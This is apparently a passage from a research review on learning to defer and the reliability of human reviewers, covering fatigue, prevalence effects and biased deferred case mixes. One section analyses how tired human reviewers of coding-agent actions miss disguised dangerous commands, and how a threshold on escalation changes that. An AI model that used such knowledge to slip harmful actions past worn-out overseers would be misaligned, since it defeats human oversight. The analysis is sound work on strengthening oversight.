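Mou and colleagues looked for drift in individual people. They used CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each labelled 200 CIFAR-10 photographs in a known order. Only eighteen workers (0.7%) were more than 10 percentage points less accurate on their second hundred photographs than on their first, and nine of the eighteen had passed the dataset's attention checks. If every worker had a steady accuracy of 94.9%, the average, chance would produce only one or two drops that large, so most of the eighteen probably did become less accurate.

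Crowd workers seem to be stable over longer periods too. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) followed people who did the same kinds of labelling task for a long time, and found that their accuracy fell by 1.5% on average, which was not statistically significant. They also got faster with practice. Their accuracy may have stayed stable because tired workers stop or take a break, which a fraud analyst or a doctor on shift may not be able to do.

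### A moving threshold

Psychologists call the loss of performance during long monitoring tasks the *vigilance decrement*. The first evidence came from radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) defines it as either a fall in the share of targets people catch or a rise in the share of normal cases they clear. By this definition, a reviewer who only becomes less willing to raise an alarm shows a decrement, even if they make fewer errors overall.

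Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the work of 360 experts who read mammograms from over a million women in England. They tracked each expert's performance over as many as 200 women's mammograms read without a break of 20 minutes or more. The rate at which experts found cancers did not change, but the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th woman. The average time per woman also fell, from 74 to 55 seconds. The experts therefore became more accurate as they went on, because they found cancers at the same rate while recalling fewer women who didn't have cancer.

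In half of the trial, two experts read the same list in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on, so easier cases late in the list can't explain the result. However, the experts could choose their own pace and breaks, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues warn against assuming that the result holds for other kinds of monitoring.

In Norway, the same shift came with a small loss. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, modelled 2.9 million screening readings by their position in a batch, meaning a run of readings without a 15-minute break. The first two columns below come from their paper. The last two are calculated from the first two, using the signal detection formulas for a reviewer's sensitivity $d'$ (how well they tell the two kinds of case apart) and criterion $c$ (how reluctant they are to raise an alarm).

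| Position in batch | Cancers caught | Normal cases cleared | Sensitivity ($d'$) | Criterion ($c$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 94.8% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 86.9% | 95.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 84.8% | 96.2% | 2.80 | 0.37 |

The radiologists' ability to tell cancer from normal tissue barely changed over 190 readings, but they became steadily more reluctant to flag a possible cancer. An error model for this task could hold sensitivity, $d'$, at 2.8 and raise the decision criterion, $c$, by a little under 0.1 for every hundred readings. A model with a single accuracy that falls over the session would wrongly predict that total errors rise.

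Whether the later readings are worse depends on how much more harm a missed cancer does than a false alarm. About five in every thousand readings in the Norwegian data involved a cancer. At that rate, a radiologist at position 200 misses about 0.18 more cancers per thousand readings than at position 10 and raises about 14 fewer false alarms. That is roughly 75 fewer false alarms for each extra missed cancer. The catch rates in the table are too high in absolute terms, because Backmann and colleagues counted only cancers that at least one of the two radiologists on each case had flagged.

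Approval may drift in the same direction over months. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents on GitHub. The reviewers approved 30.5% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.6% in the second. Just over half became more approving and 28% became less so. Nobody checked whether the approved code was correct, so the reviewers may have grown careless, the agents may have improved, or the reviewers may have learned which submissions to trust. The reviewers' written comments stayed as specific and actionable as before, which is slight evidence against carelessness. But the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar permission prompts with less care over time, and Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

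### FALCON: accuracy as a function of workload

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a tiring reviewer into the deferral rule. Their method, FALCON, makes the reviewer's accuracy $w$ depend on $\rho$, the number of cases the reviewer has decided so far in the session:

$$w(\rho)=\begin{cases}w_0+(w_{\text{peak}}-w_0)\left(\dfrac{\rho}{\hat\rho L}\right)^2 & \text{if } 0\le\rho\le\hat\rho L\\[2ex] w_{\text{base}}+\dfrac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{\,k(\rho-\bar\rho L)}} & \text{if } \rho>\hat\rho L\end{cases}$$

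The first line models warm-up, in which accuracy rises from a starting level $w_0$ to a peak $w_{\text{peak}}$. The second models fatigue, in which accuracy falls along an S-shaped curve towards a floor $w_{\text{base}}$. Accuracy peaks after $\hat\rho L$ reviews and has fallen halfway to the floor after $\bar\rho L$ reviews, where $L$ is the number of cases in the session, including those the AI decides. $k$ sets how steep the fall is.

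Zhang and colleagues give three example settings, and the table shows points on each resulting curve for a session of 200 cases. For reviewer A, the settings are $w_0=0.9$, $w_{\text{peak}}=1$, $w_{\text{base}}=0.7$, $k=0.1$, $\bar\rho=0.375$ and $\hat\rho=0.05$, so accuracy peaks at 10 reviews and reaches the midpoint of its decline at 75. After 50 reviews, the accuracy is $0.7+0.3/(1+e^{-2.5})=97.7\%$.

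| Reviews done | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 50 | 97.7% | 94.5% | 90.0% |
| 100 | 72.3% | 72.5% | 89.5% |
| 150 | 70.0% | 50.5% | 60.1% |

Workload rises by one when the system defers a case and stays the same when the AI decides it. The reviewer doesn't recover during quiet periods, but workload resets to zero at the start of each session, as if after a night's sleep. The chance of error is the same for easy and hard cases, and a reviewer who errs picks one of the wrong labels at random.

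Under these assumptions, the system has to consider how deferring a case affects the reviewer's later decisions. A reviewer who decides $n$ cases is expected to get $w(0)+w(1)+\dots+w(n-1)$ of them right, whichever cases they are. Suppose the system is going to send reviewer A 100 cases over the session. Early on, it meets one more case, on which the AI is 90% likely to be right and the reviewer, now warmed up, is 99% likely. The system should keep this case, even though the reviewer is more likely to get it right. Deferring it would move every later review one step further along the curve, so the reviewer's expected total over 101 reviews would rise by only $w(100)=0.72$ right answers, compared with the 0.90 the AI would add by deciding the case.

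Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a session as a *constrained Markov decision process*, a standard framework for choosing a series of actions when each one affects the situation that follows and some running total has limits. The state is the current case together with the workload $\rho$. The action is to keep the case or defer it. The system earns $r_t=1$ if the final answer on case $t$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $c_t$ is 1 if it defers the case and 0 otherwise. The problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

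$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d_l\le\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d_u$$

The limits $d_l$ and $d_u$ bound the reviewer's share of the work. For a coverage of about 40%, Zhang and colleagues required the system to defer between 55% and 65% of cases. They trained the policy by reinforcement learning, using trial and error over many simulated sessions. During training, one penalty grew while the policy deferred too much, and another grew while it deferred too little. The curve's parameters varied from session to session so that the policy would learn to handle reviewers who tire at different speeds.

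Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier deferral methods on four sets of images: everyday photographs, slides of colon tissue, microscope images of collagen fibres, and pictures labelled by the emotion they evoke. They scored each method by the area under the curve of team accuracy against coverage, which is roughly the team's average accuracy across all coverage levels. FALCON beat the best rival on every set, by between 0.9 and 3.0 points. On the photographs, they also varied how fast the reviewer tired.

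| Simulated reviewer | FALCON, trained on this pattern | Best rival, trained on this pattern | FALCON, trained on mixed patterns | Best rival, trained on mixed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accuracy | 79.6 | 78.8 | 79.7 | 77.3 |
| Normal fatigue | 76.9 | 73.1 | 76.2 | 71.6 |
| Rapid fatigue | 72.4 | 67.4 | 71.7 | 67.5 |

When each method was tested on the fatigue pattern it had trained on, FALCON's lead grew from 0.8 to 5.0 points as fatigue became steeper. The other methods used one fixed rule for a reviewer whose accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 steps. Adding a memory of the session to the simplest of these methods, without FALCON's training, improved its results when the AI kept most cases but worsened them when the AI deferred most cases. So FALCON's advantage does not come from its memory alone.

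The benchmark favours FALCON because the simulated reviewers tire according to the same formula that FALCON trains on, and FALCON is always given the exact workload. It also makes teamwork look good, because a reviewer who decides all 200 photographs alone spends much of the session near minimum accuracy, so almost any sharing of the work does better. Zhang and colleagues found that when the reviewer's accuracy hardly changed, no deferral method did better at intermediate coverage than the AI or the human alone.

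The simulated fatigue is also much stronger than most measured fatigue. In the photograph test, the floor was between 40% and 50% accuracy, whereas the Norwegian radiologists' catch rate fell by less than four points over 190 readings. Zhang and colleagues did run one test with a measured fatigue curve, from a 1997 study in which radiologists' catch rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. FALCON again did best, without retraining. However, only the curve came from people. The team applied it to images of colon tissue and used a random number generator to choose which answers were wrong.

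Zhang and colleagues list further limits, including the assumption that every case tires the reviewer equally. Deferral systems mostly send people difficult cases, which are probably more tiring, so a reviewer might tire faster than a count of cases would predict.

### EDA-L2D: reading the reviewer's recent record

Workload alone can't describe a reviewer who recovers after lunch or loses concentration for ten minutes. Mou and colleagues avoid choosing a curve. Their method, EDA-L2D (expert-drift-adapted learning to defer), lets the reviewer's chance of being right depend on $t$, the position of the case in the session. The optimal rule defers when

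$$P_t(M_t=Y\mid X=x)\;\ge\;\max_y P(Y=y\mid X=x)$$

This is the optimal rule of Mozannar and Sontag, except that the reviewer's accuracy can change over time. The AI's accuracy stays fixed because the classifier doesn't tire. Tracking the reviewer therefore helps only if which of the two is more accurate on some kind of case changes during the session. If a radiologist is more accurate than the AI on some kind of scan at 9 a.m. and still more accurate at 5 p.m., the right decision is to defer at both times, however much the radiologist has tired.

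Mou and colleagues built two versions. The simpler one learns a separate deferral score for each position in the session, so it can learn that the reviewer tends to do poorly around the 40th case. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one case to the next. For each case, it receives the case's features and whether the reviewer's last answer was right. In deployment, the reviewer's correctness is known only for deferred cases, and only if someone later establishes the correct answer. When the AI handles a case itself, the network keeps using the most recent result it has.

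For the main test, Mou and colleagues picked three of the eighteen CIFAR-10H workers whose accuracy had dropped. Annotator 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then got much worse. Annotator 1004 fell briefly to about 15% accuracy around the 100th photograph, then recovered fully. Annotator 54 improved at first, stayed near-perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. They smoothed each worker's record, compressed it to 50 steps, and used it as the accuracy curve of a simulated reviewer. The standard rule in the table is ordinary learning to defer, which does not account for time.

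| Reviewer | Standard rule | One score per position | Recurrent network | Recurrent network, no feedback on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 454 | 90.38% | 93.83% | 93.70% | 93.34% |
| Annotator 1004 | 91.51% | 93.52% | 93.66% | 93.62% |
| Annotator 54 | 93.93% | 94.86% | 94.84% | 94.80% |

The figures are team accuracy. Both versions gain about 1 to 3.5 points over the standard rule by deferring more when the reviewer is accurate and less when the reviewer is not. Removing feedback on the reviewer's answers lowers the recurrent network's result by at most 0.36 points, because when a reviewer follows the same curve in training and in use, the position in the session is enough to predict their accuracy.

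Feedback matters more when the reviewer's accuracy changes unexpectedly. Mou and colleagues lowered it by 15 points for five steps, at a point in the session where training had not prepared the network for a drop. During the drop, feedback added 0.58 points for annotator 454, compared with 0.37 over the same steps without one. When they extended the session by ten steps, the recurrent network could do worse than the standard rule. It trailed the rule by 1.6 points when annotator 54 was 10 points below the usual level in the added steps. The simpler version, which reused its last score, stayed ahead of the standard rule in every such test.

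Another test used the annotators' real answers, replayed in their original order. This is harder because real people's errors depend on the photograph as well as on the time. The recurrent network raised team accuracy from 87.7% to 91.5% for annotator 454, from 89.0% to 90.8% for annotator 1004, and from 95.3% to 96.1% for annotator 54. Only the first two gains are statistically significant.

These gains are probably larger than a working system would get. Mou and colleagues estimated each curve from the same 200 answers they replayed, so the curves already reflected when each person's lapses occurred. Nobody could have predicted from earlier sessions that annotator 1004 would lose concentration around the 100th photograph. The replay does show that there is still a gain when errors depend on the image. A fair test of forecasting would need several sessions from the same person, with the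 last one held out for testing.

A second experiment, on CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays, simulated a radiologist whose accuracy changes over a working week. Mou and colleagues took the weekly pattern from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. The trainees' preliminary reports differed more from the final, supervised versions as each day went on, with a partial recovery around lunch that weakened towards Friday. The team scaled this pattern so that the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from 69.5% to 88.5%. Even that range was generous, because it was the gap between the findings on which individual radiologists had done worst and best, which is unrelated to the time of day.

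At that scale, Mou and colleagues found the drift too small to change the deferral decisions over the week. They therefore amplified it until the simulated radiologist's accuracy swung between 50% and 100%, which they call a stress test. Under the amplified drift, the recurrent network raised the average AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836, and the simpler version reached 0.837. (AUROC is the chance that a random X-ray with a given finding gets a higher score than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) The experiment shows that the method can follow a strongly drifting radiologist. The need to amplify the drift also implies that a rule that ignores time would do about as well for a radiologist who drifts by a more realistic amount.

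Mou and colleagues also tested a reviewer who improves with practice. In a task of sorting tweets into hate speech, merely offensive posts and neither, the simulated reviewer is right on tweet $t$ with probability

$$p_t=1-0.35\,t^{-0.8}$$

This gives the reviewer an accuracy of 65% on the first tweet, 80% on the second, 88.5% on the fourth and 94.5% on the tenth. The classifier alone is right about 88% of the time, so on average the reviewer overtakes it at the fourth tweet. The recurrent network improved team accuracy from 93.0% to 93.9%. With a reviewer whose accuracy fell steadily from 100% to 55%, the gain was 1.35 points. The curves are invented, and a warm-up of four tweets is very short, but the same reasoning applies to an analyst's first cases after a holiday. A rule that starts by sending the analyst the cases the AI is least sure of would send them when the analyst is least ready.

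Like other deferral systems, EDA-L2D learns only about the reviewers it defers to, so if it avoids a reviewer after a bad hour, it can't detect when that reviewer recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to such a reviewer to check. They also warn that an hour-by-hour record of a person's errors could be used to monitor employees, and recommend using it only for deferral decisions.

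How careful people are can also depend on recent experience. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues, for example, became more careful after seeing an agent fail. Neither a count of reviews nor the position in a session would capture that effect. Asking reviewers how sure they are would probably not help either, because seeing the previous round's outcome did not make the programmers' confidence more accurate.

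### When more review catches fewer errors

If each review makes the next one worse, sending every case to a person can be less safe than sending only some. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, analyses this for coding agents. A guard that combines fixed rules with a language model assigns a risk score from 0 to 100 to each action the agent proposes. Actions below a threshold run automatically and the rest go to a person. The share that goes to a person is the *escalation rate*, or one minus the coverage.

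Turan tested the guard on 125 actions, from harmless commands to disguised attempts to delete files. With a reviewer who is always right, the cheapest policy was to escalate almost everything, because the guard could not reliably separate dangerous actions from safe ones and a miss cost up to 50 times as much as a false alarm. Turan then replaced the perfect reviewer with one whose reliability after $\ell$ reviews is

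$$r(\ell)=\max\big(0.2,\;1-0.02\,\max(0,\ell-C)\big)$$

The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first $C$ reviews, where $C$ is the reviewer's capacity. Each further review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 100% at the 25th review, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

This changes the best policy, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the reviewer's capacity is 25. If the guard escalates 25 actions that include 8 of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches all 8, and the 2 that were not escalated get through. If it escalates all 100, with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them, the harmless actions use up much of the reviewer's attention, so average reliability is 55.6% and between 4 and 5 dangerous actions get through.

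The case for escalating less depends on both a guard that is good at finding dangerous actions and a reviewer who tires. If the 25 actions the guard escalated had included only 5 of the dangerous ones, the reviewer would have caught 5, fewer than the 5.6 they would catch on average by reviewing everything.

Turan swept the threshold over the 125 actions for three capacities:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best rate | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
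|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, escalating everything let through more dangerous actions than escalating at the best rate. The best rate is the same for capacities of 10 and 25, so it is not very sensitive to capacity. It is still not safe, since 42% of dangerous actions get through at a capacity of 25.

The result follows directly from assuming that reviewers tire steadily, as Turan acknowledges. Turan measured no human reviewers and names fitting $r(\ell)$ to real people as the next step. One person judged which actions to label dangerous. Three simulated reviewers, each a language model playing a role such as "cautious" or "pragmatic", agreed only moderately about the labels.

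The 64% figure is also specific to the test. Turan chose difficult actions, and 83 of the 125 counted as dangerous. Dangerous actions are much rarer among ordinary commands, so the best escalation rate would probably be far lower. In the formula, the reviewer tires as the number of reviews grows, so a rate means little without the length of the session. Escalating 64% of 125 actions produces 80 reviews, the same number as escalating 8% of 1,000 actions.

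The shape of the assumed curve matters too. The English screening experts would fit the formula only with a capacity of at least 200, in which case fatigue would be no reason to ration their reviews, though long queues might be. If the reviewer in the invented example instead had the catch rates of Anthropic's testers (about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 prompts), they would catch about 1.4 of the 10 dangerous actions when 25 actions were escalated and about 1.1 when all 100 were. Escalating fewer would still be slightly better, but more than 8 of the 10 would get through either way, because the reviewer misses most dangerous actions even when fresh.

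## Reviewer errors caused by which cases are sent

The mix of cases a reviewer receives can change their answers, even when they are fresh. A fraud analyst who has just cleared thirty harmless purchases may look at the next one less suspiciously than an analyst who has just blocked thirty frauds. Most deferral methods leave no room for this. They need the reviewer's chance of being right on a case, and they estimate it from the case alone:

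$$P(M=Y\mid X=x)$$

In use, the system gets

$$P(M=Y\mid X=x,\;r)$$

where $r$ is the deferral rule, which also determines every other case the reviewer sees. The *invariance assumption* is that the two are equal for every rule that defers $x$. Someone who breaks it is a *policy-dependent reviewer*. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, point out that deferral research generally makes this assumption, and that its tests had used either simulated answers or answers people gave with no AI involved. Even Mou and colleagues, who let the reviewer's accuracy drift, write it as a function of the case and the time only.

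Changing the deferral rule can raise or lower a reviewer's accuracy on the deferred cases without violating the assumption, because the new rule may select easier or harder cases. Accuracy drag works this way. The assumption fails only if the reviewer answers *the same case* differently because of the other cases they are sent, so a test of it has to give reviewers the same cases in different mixes.

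If it fails, the system has to account for how each deferral affects the reviewer's other answers. FALCON accounts for the effect of the number of cases but not of their mix.

### People miss rare targets more often

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. This *prevalence effect* is the best-documented reaction to the mix of cases. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

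Training does not remove the effect. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found that newly trained screeners detected a larger share of the threats in X-rayed bags when threats were common than when they were rare.

The most realistic evidence comes from a hospital study, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Fourteen radiologists agreed to have test cases mixed into their ordinary screening work. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, slowly enough that only about 1% of the cases the radiologists read showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 test cases in one laboratory session, where half showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the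 laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

False alarms rose instead, from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, though that difference was not statistically significant. By the signal detection formulas, the criterion fell from 0.16 to −0.28, so the radiologists became readier to raise an alarm. Their sensitivity (d′) also seems to have risen, from about 1.4 to 1.8, but with only 50 cases of each kind this could be chance. The settings differed in more than the mix of cases, because in the laboratory the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient was waiting. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful.

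Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Making targets rare raised the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations on average and did not reliably change sensitivity. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The average is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts. In one exception, a lesion search described in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, rarity did not increase misses even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

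Raising the criterion as targets become rarer can be correct, because the best criterion also rises. Evans and colleagues call this habit adaptive in most of life, but it is harmful when a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

Deferral can reduce reviewers' misses through the prevalence effect. If 1% of a shop's purchases are fraudulent but half of the deferred ones are, the analyst who reviews the deferred purchases should miss fewer frauds than a colleague who checks everything. A model fitted to the colleague's record would underestimate the analyst's ability to catch fraud. The opposite happens when the AI handles the clear frauds and defers mostly false alarms.

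### Without feedback, the effect can vanish or reverse

In most laboratory studies, people learn after each answer whether they were right. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) tested how much this feedback matters. In a phone app, 803 people, many of them medical students, judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. They saw blocks of 80 images, of which 20% or 50% were melanomas, either with or without feedback. With feedback, people became more reluctant to answer "melanoma" when it was rare. Without feedback, they became very slightly more willing to, but the change was not significant.

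Wolfe relates this to a 2018 study by Levari and colleagues, in which people judged dots on a scale from blue to purple. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call more of the ambiguous ones blue, an effect called *prevalence-induced concept change*. One suggested mechanism is that people who keep giving the same answer without feedback start to doubt their idea of the rare category and widen it. With feedback, each confirmed "no" teaches them that the category is rare.

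The pattern is clearest in tasks that involve sorting a single item into a category. Caruso and colleagues report that in searches for a target among distractors, withholding feedback usually weakens the prevalence effect without reversing it. Their pooled shift was about one standard deviation larger with feedback after every answer than with none.

Reviewers in a deferral system seldom get such feedback. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security staff who check identity cards, points out that a screener would be unnecessary if someone already knew the right answer. So laboratory results obtained with feedback may not apply to deferral. But the radiologists in the hospital study had no immediate feedback in the clinic either, and they still missed more cancers there. They knew from long experience that cancer is rare in screening. A reviewer's belief about the mix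 of cases may therefore matter more than feedback, which is one of several ways to acquire that belief.

### Lopsided deferred sets: X-rays and galaxies

In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) extended this question to learning to defer. They tested first whether deferral methods produce lopsided sets of cases, then whether such sets change people's answers.

They used three deferral methods. One defers the cases the classifier is least confident about, another compares the classifier's confidence with a model of human error, and the third uses the smooth training loss of Mozannar and colleagues. On a large set of chest X-rays, 3.21% of the training images showed a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). At 90% coverage, each method deferred about 10% of all images but between 38% and 48% of those with a pneumothorax. A classifier tends to be unsure about a class it has seen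 few examples of, so it defers more of those cases.

The rare class is over-sent, but if the test images contained the same 3.21% pneumothorax, it would make up between 12% and 16% of the deferred set. The reviewer would still see mostly the majority class, though in a less lopsided mix than in the hospital as a whole.

Pesenti and colleagues removed examples of one class from the training data of three other datasets so that the deferred sets would be dominated by that class. In galaxy images, the share of that class in the deferred set rose from about half to 90% or 91% with two methods and to 67% with the third. In tweets sorted for hate speech, it rose from about half to 90–93% with every method. These figures apply to systems whose training data lacked a class that is common in use, as when a hospital buys a model trained on a different population.

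In the second experiment, participants recruited online judged such sets. Each classed 150 galaxies, all from pictures the third method had deferred, as "smooth" or "non-smooth" (with spiral arms, a bar or other structure). Of 300 recruits, 226 remained after the researchers excluded those who had repeatedly left the browser tab. One group saw an even mix, one saw 90% smooth galaxies and one saw 90% non-smooth galaxies. All three groups' pictures came from the same two pools of 135, so differences between the groups reflect the mix and not the pictures. Participants knew that an AI had passed the pictures on, but the researchers did not tell them the proportions or whether their answers were right.

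| Mix | Right on smooth galaxies | Right on non-smooth galaxies | Right overall | Sensitivity ($d'$) | Criterion ($c$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | about 86% | 65% | 1.4 | −0.39 |
| Even | 72% | about 78% | 75% | 1.4 | −0.09 |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% | 1.2 | 0.21 |

The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies, with "non-smooth" as the target, so a negative criterion means a bias towards answering "non-smooth". Two of the accuracies on non-smooth galaxies are calculated from the overall figures.

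Participants were worst on whichever class was most common, whereas under the prevalence effect they would have overlooked the rare one. Sensitivity hardly changed, so they could tell the two classes apart about equally well in every mix, but they leaned towards the rarer answer. In the first group 90% of the galaxies were smooth, and by these figures participants called only 57% of them smooth. All the differences between groups were significant except the one between 72% and 79%.

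A developer who tested reviewers only on an even mix would have overestimated their accuracy in the other two groups. A fixed confusion matrix taken from the even group predicts overall accuracy of 73% in the first group and 77% in the third, but actual accuracy was eight and eleven points lower, respectively. Accuracy was steady across the three blocks of 50 pictures, so fatigue doesn't explain the gap.

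Pesenti and colleagues suggest that the cause is the *test-taker's effect*. Students in a multiple-choice exam expect the right answers to be scattered, so after marking "B" five times in a row they begin to doubt themselves and may change a correct answer. Likewise, someone who has called twelve galaxies smooth may decide that a non-smooth one is overdue.

They call the evidence for this exploratory. They had predicted that lopsided sets would affect people and proposed two possible mechanisms. They looked for the test-taker's effect after the results contradicted the other mechanism. They analysed the cases where a participant switched from one answer to the other. In the two lopsided groups, the longer the preceding run of identical answers, the less often the switch was right. In the even group, run length made no such difference.

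But a reviewer who judged every picture independently would produce the same pattern. With the accuracies in the table's first row, such a reviewer would be right about 64% of the time when switching after a single answer, 43% after five identical answers, and 27% after ten. Long runs in this group are nearly always runs of "smooth", so they end with a switch to "non-smooth", and only one in five "non-smooth" answers is right because so few galaxies are non-smooth. In the even group, the same calculation gives about 75% whatever the length of the run. The analysis therefore can't show that the runs themselves caused errors.

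Concept change explains the main result at least as well. Participants sorted single items along a continuum without feedback, and they widened the category that became rare. The shift was much larger than in Wolfe's study of moles, though the mix of cases was also more extreme.

The study provides strong evidence against invariance, because participants gave different answers for the same pictures depending on which other pictures they saw. It is uncertain how far this result extends to professionals. The participants were lay people who had seen a dozen example pictures and done four practice trials, whereas a radiologist or fraud analyst arrives with firm expectations about how common each class is. The researchers had also removed poor-quality images and those on which the original annotators disagreed most, so the pictures were cleaner than a real deferred set.

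### When the system sends cases that suit people

Hemmer and colleagues report a much more positive result. They used a classifier and a separate model of human error to choose which of Steyvers and colleagues' distorted photographs to defer. They asked 196 people to label 20 images each. One group received deferred images and knew it, a second received deferred images without being told, and a third received random images.

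| Group | Accuracy | Confidence in own ability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred images, told | 84.5% | 5.29 |
| Deferred images, not told | 83.7% | 5.37 |
| Random images | 67.1% | 4.63 |

The AI was right on only 60% of the deferred images. The team reached 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone and 67.1% for people alone. Participants who got deferred images were also more satisfied with the task.

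This is the reverse of accuracy drag, but it doesn't contradict the galaxy study, because the groups given deferred images saw different images from the group given random ones. The system had picked images that people were likely to get right, which alone could explain the whole gain. The images also came from 16 equally common classes, so the deferred set probably had no dominant answer for people to react to.

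Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the gain to *self-efficacy*, people's belief that they can do a task. In their analysis, deferral added about 3.4 correct answers out of 20, of which about 0.5 came through higher self-efficacy. That share is uncertain because participants rated their ability after finishing the task, so doing well may have raised their self-efficacy.

The comparison between the two groups who saw deferred images does bear on invariance. Being told that an AI had chosen the images made no significant difference to accuracy, confidence or satisfaction. But in the wildlife experiment by Bondi and colleagues, a similar message improved accuracy. This may be because the deferred images were mostly hard for people in that experiment and mostly manageable in this one.

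### Remedies

Pesenti and colleagues propose telling reviewers that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed. This is easy to do and would also help to identify the cause of the errors. Reviewers who switch answers because they expect an even split should stop once they are told, whereas those whose concept has widened might not. Nobody has yet tested this on deferred cases. It could also overcorrect, because a reviewer who learns that only one case in ten is a fraud has a reason to require more evidence before calling a case fraud, which is the prevalence effect again. Wolfe notes that people search harder when told that there is probably something to find, so telling them that frauds are rare may make them search less.

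Another approach is to change the mix by adding cases that the AI could have decided itself. If 90 of 100 cases belong to one class, balancing the set takes 80 extra cases of the other, which nearly doubles the reviewer's work and adds any fatigue that comes with the higher volume. When the scarce class is the dangerous one, this also requires 80 known examples of it.

Research on the prevalence effect suggests that extra cases do little unless feedback comes with them:

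- *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried in 2007. They included slowing people down and pairing them up. Only bursts of cases with many targets and feedback raised the share of rare targets that people found, and those bursts also raised false alarms.
- In the airport study, a block with many threats and feedback improved detection in the block of rare threats that followed. Wolfe's study of moles found the same kind of carry-over, and its size did not depend on the time between blocks. Blocks without feedback had no such influence.
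- *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) scattered cases with known targets and immediate feedback among the ordinary ones. This reduced misses, but mainly for the kind of target that appeared in the probes.
- *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting catch trials, or extra cases with a known target, was no more sensitive than having two people screen every case.

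*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that false feedback also reduces this effect. Caruso and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers told people that some of their correct "no" answers were misses, which made them readier to say "yes". An employer who did this to trained staff would be lying to them about their work, and would presumably lose their trust once they found out.

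Pesenti and colleagues also suggest building the dependence into the deferral method. One simple way is to let the reviewer's criterion move with the mix:

$$c(p)=c_{1/2}+\gamma\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

$p$ is the share of deferred cases that are targets, $c_{1/2}$ is the criterion on an even mix, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the mix moves the criterion. $\gamma$ is zero under invariance, positive under the prevalence effect, and negative in the galaxy result. The mammography figures give $\gamma\approx0.10$. The galaxy figures give about −0.13 when smooth galaxies dominate and −0.14 when non-smooth ones do, so one value fits both sides. A reviewer who adjusted perfectly to the mix would have $\gamma=1/d'$, which is between 0.5 and 0.8 for the mammography radiologists. Their criterion moved in the right direction, but by much less than that.

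Suppose a system defers 1,000 purchases, 60 of them fraudulent, to an analyst who has a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0 when half the cases are fraudulent. In the last column, a missed fraud counts as much as 17.5 false alarms, the ratio that Alves and colleagues used.

| Analyst | Frauds caught out of 60 | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the mix ($\gamma=0$) | 50 | 149 | 316 |
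| Prevalence effect ($\gamma=0.10$) | 46 | 95 | 341 |
| Galaxy pattern ($\gamma=-0.14$) | 55 | 253 | 340 |

The analysts in the last two rows cost about the same but make very different errors. A bank worried about losses and a bank worried about angry customers would want different analysts.

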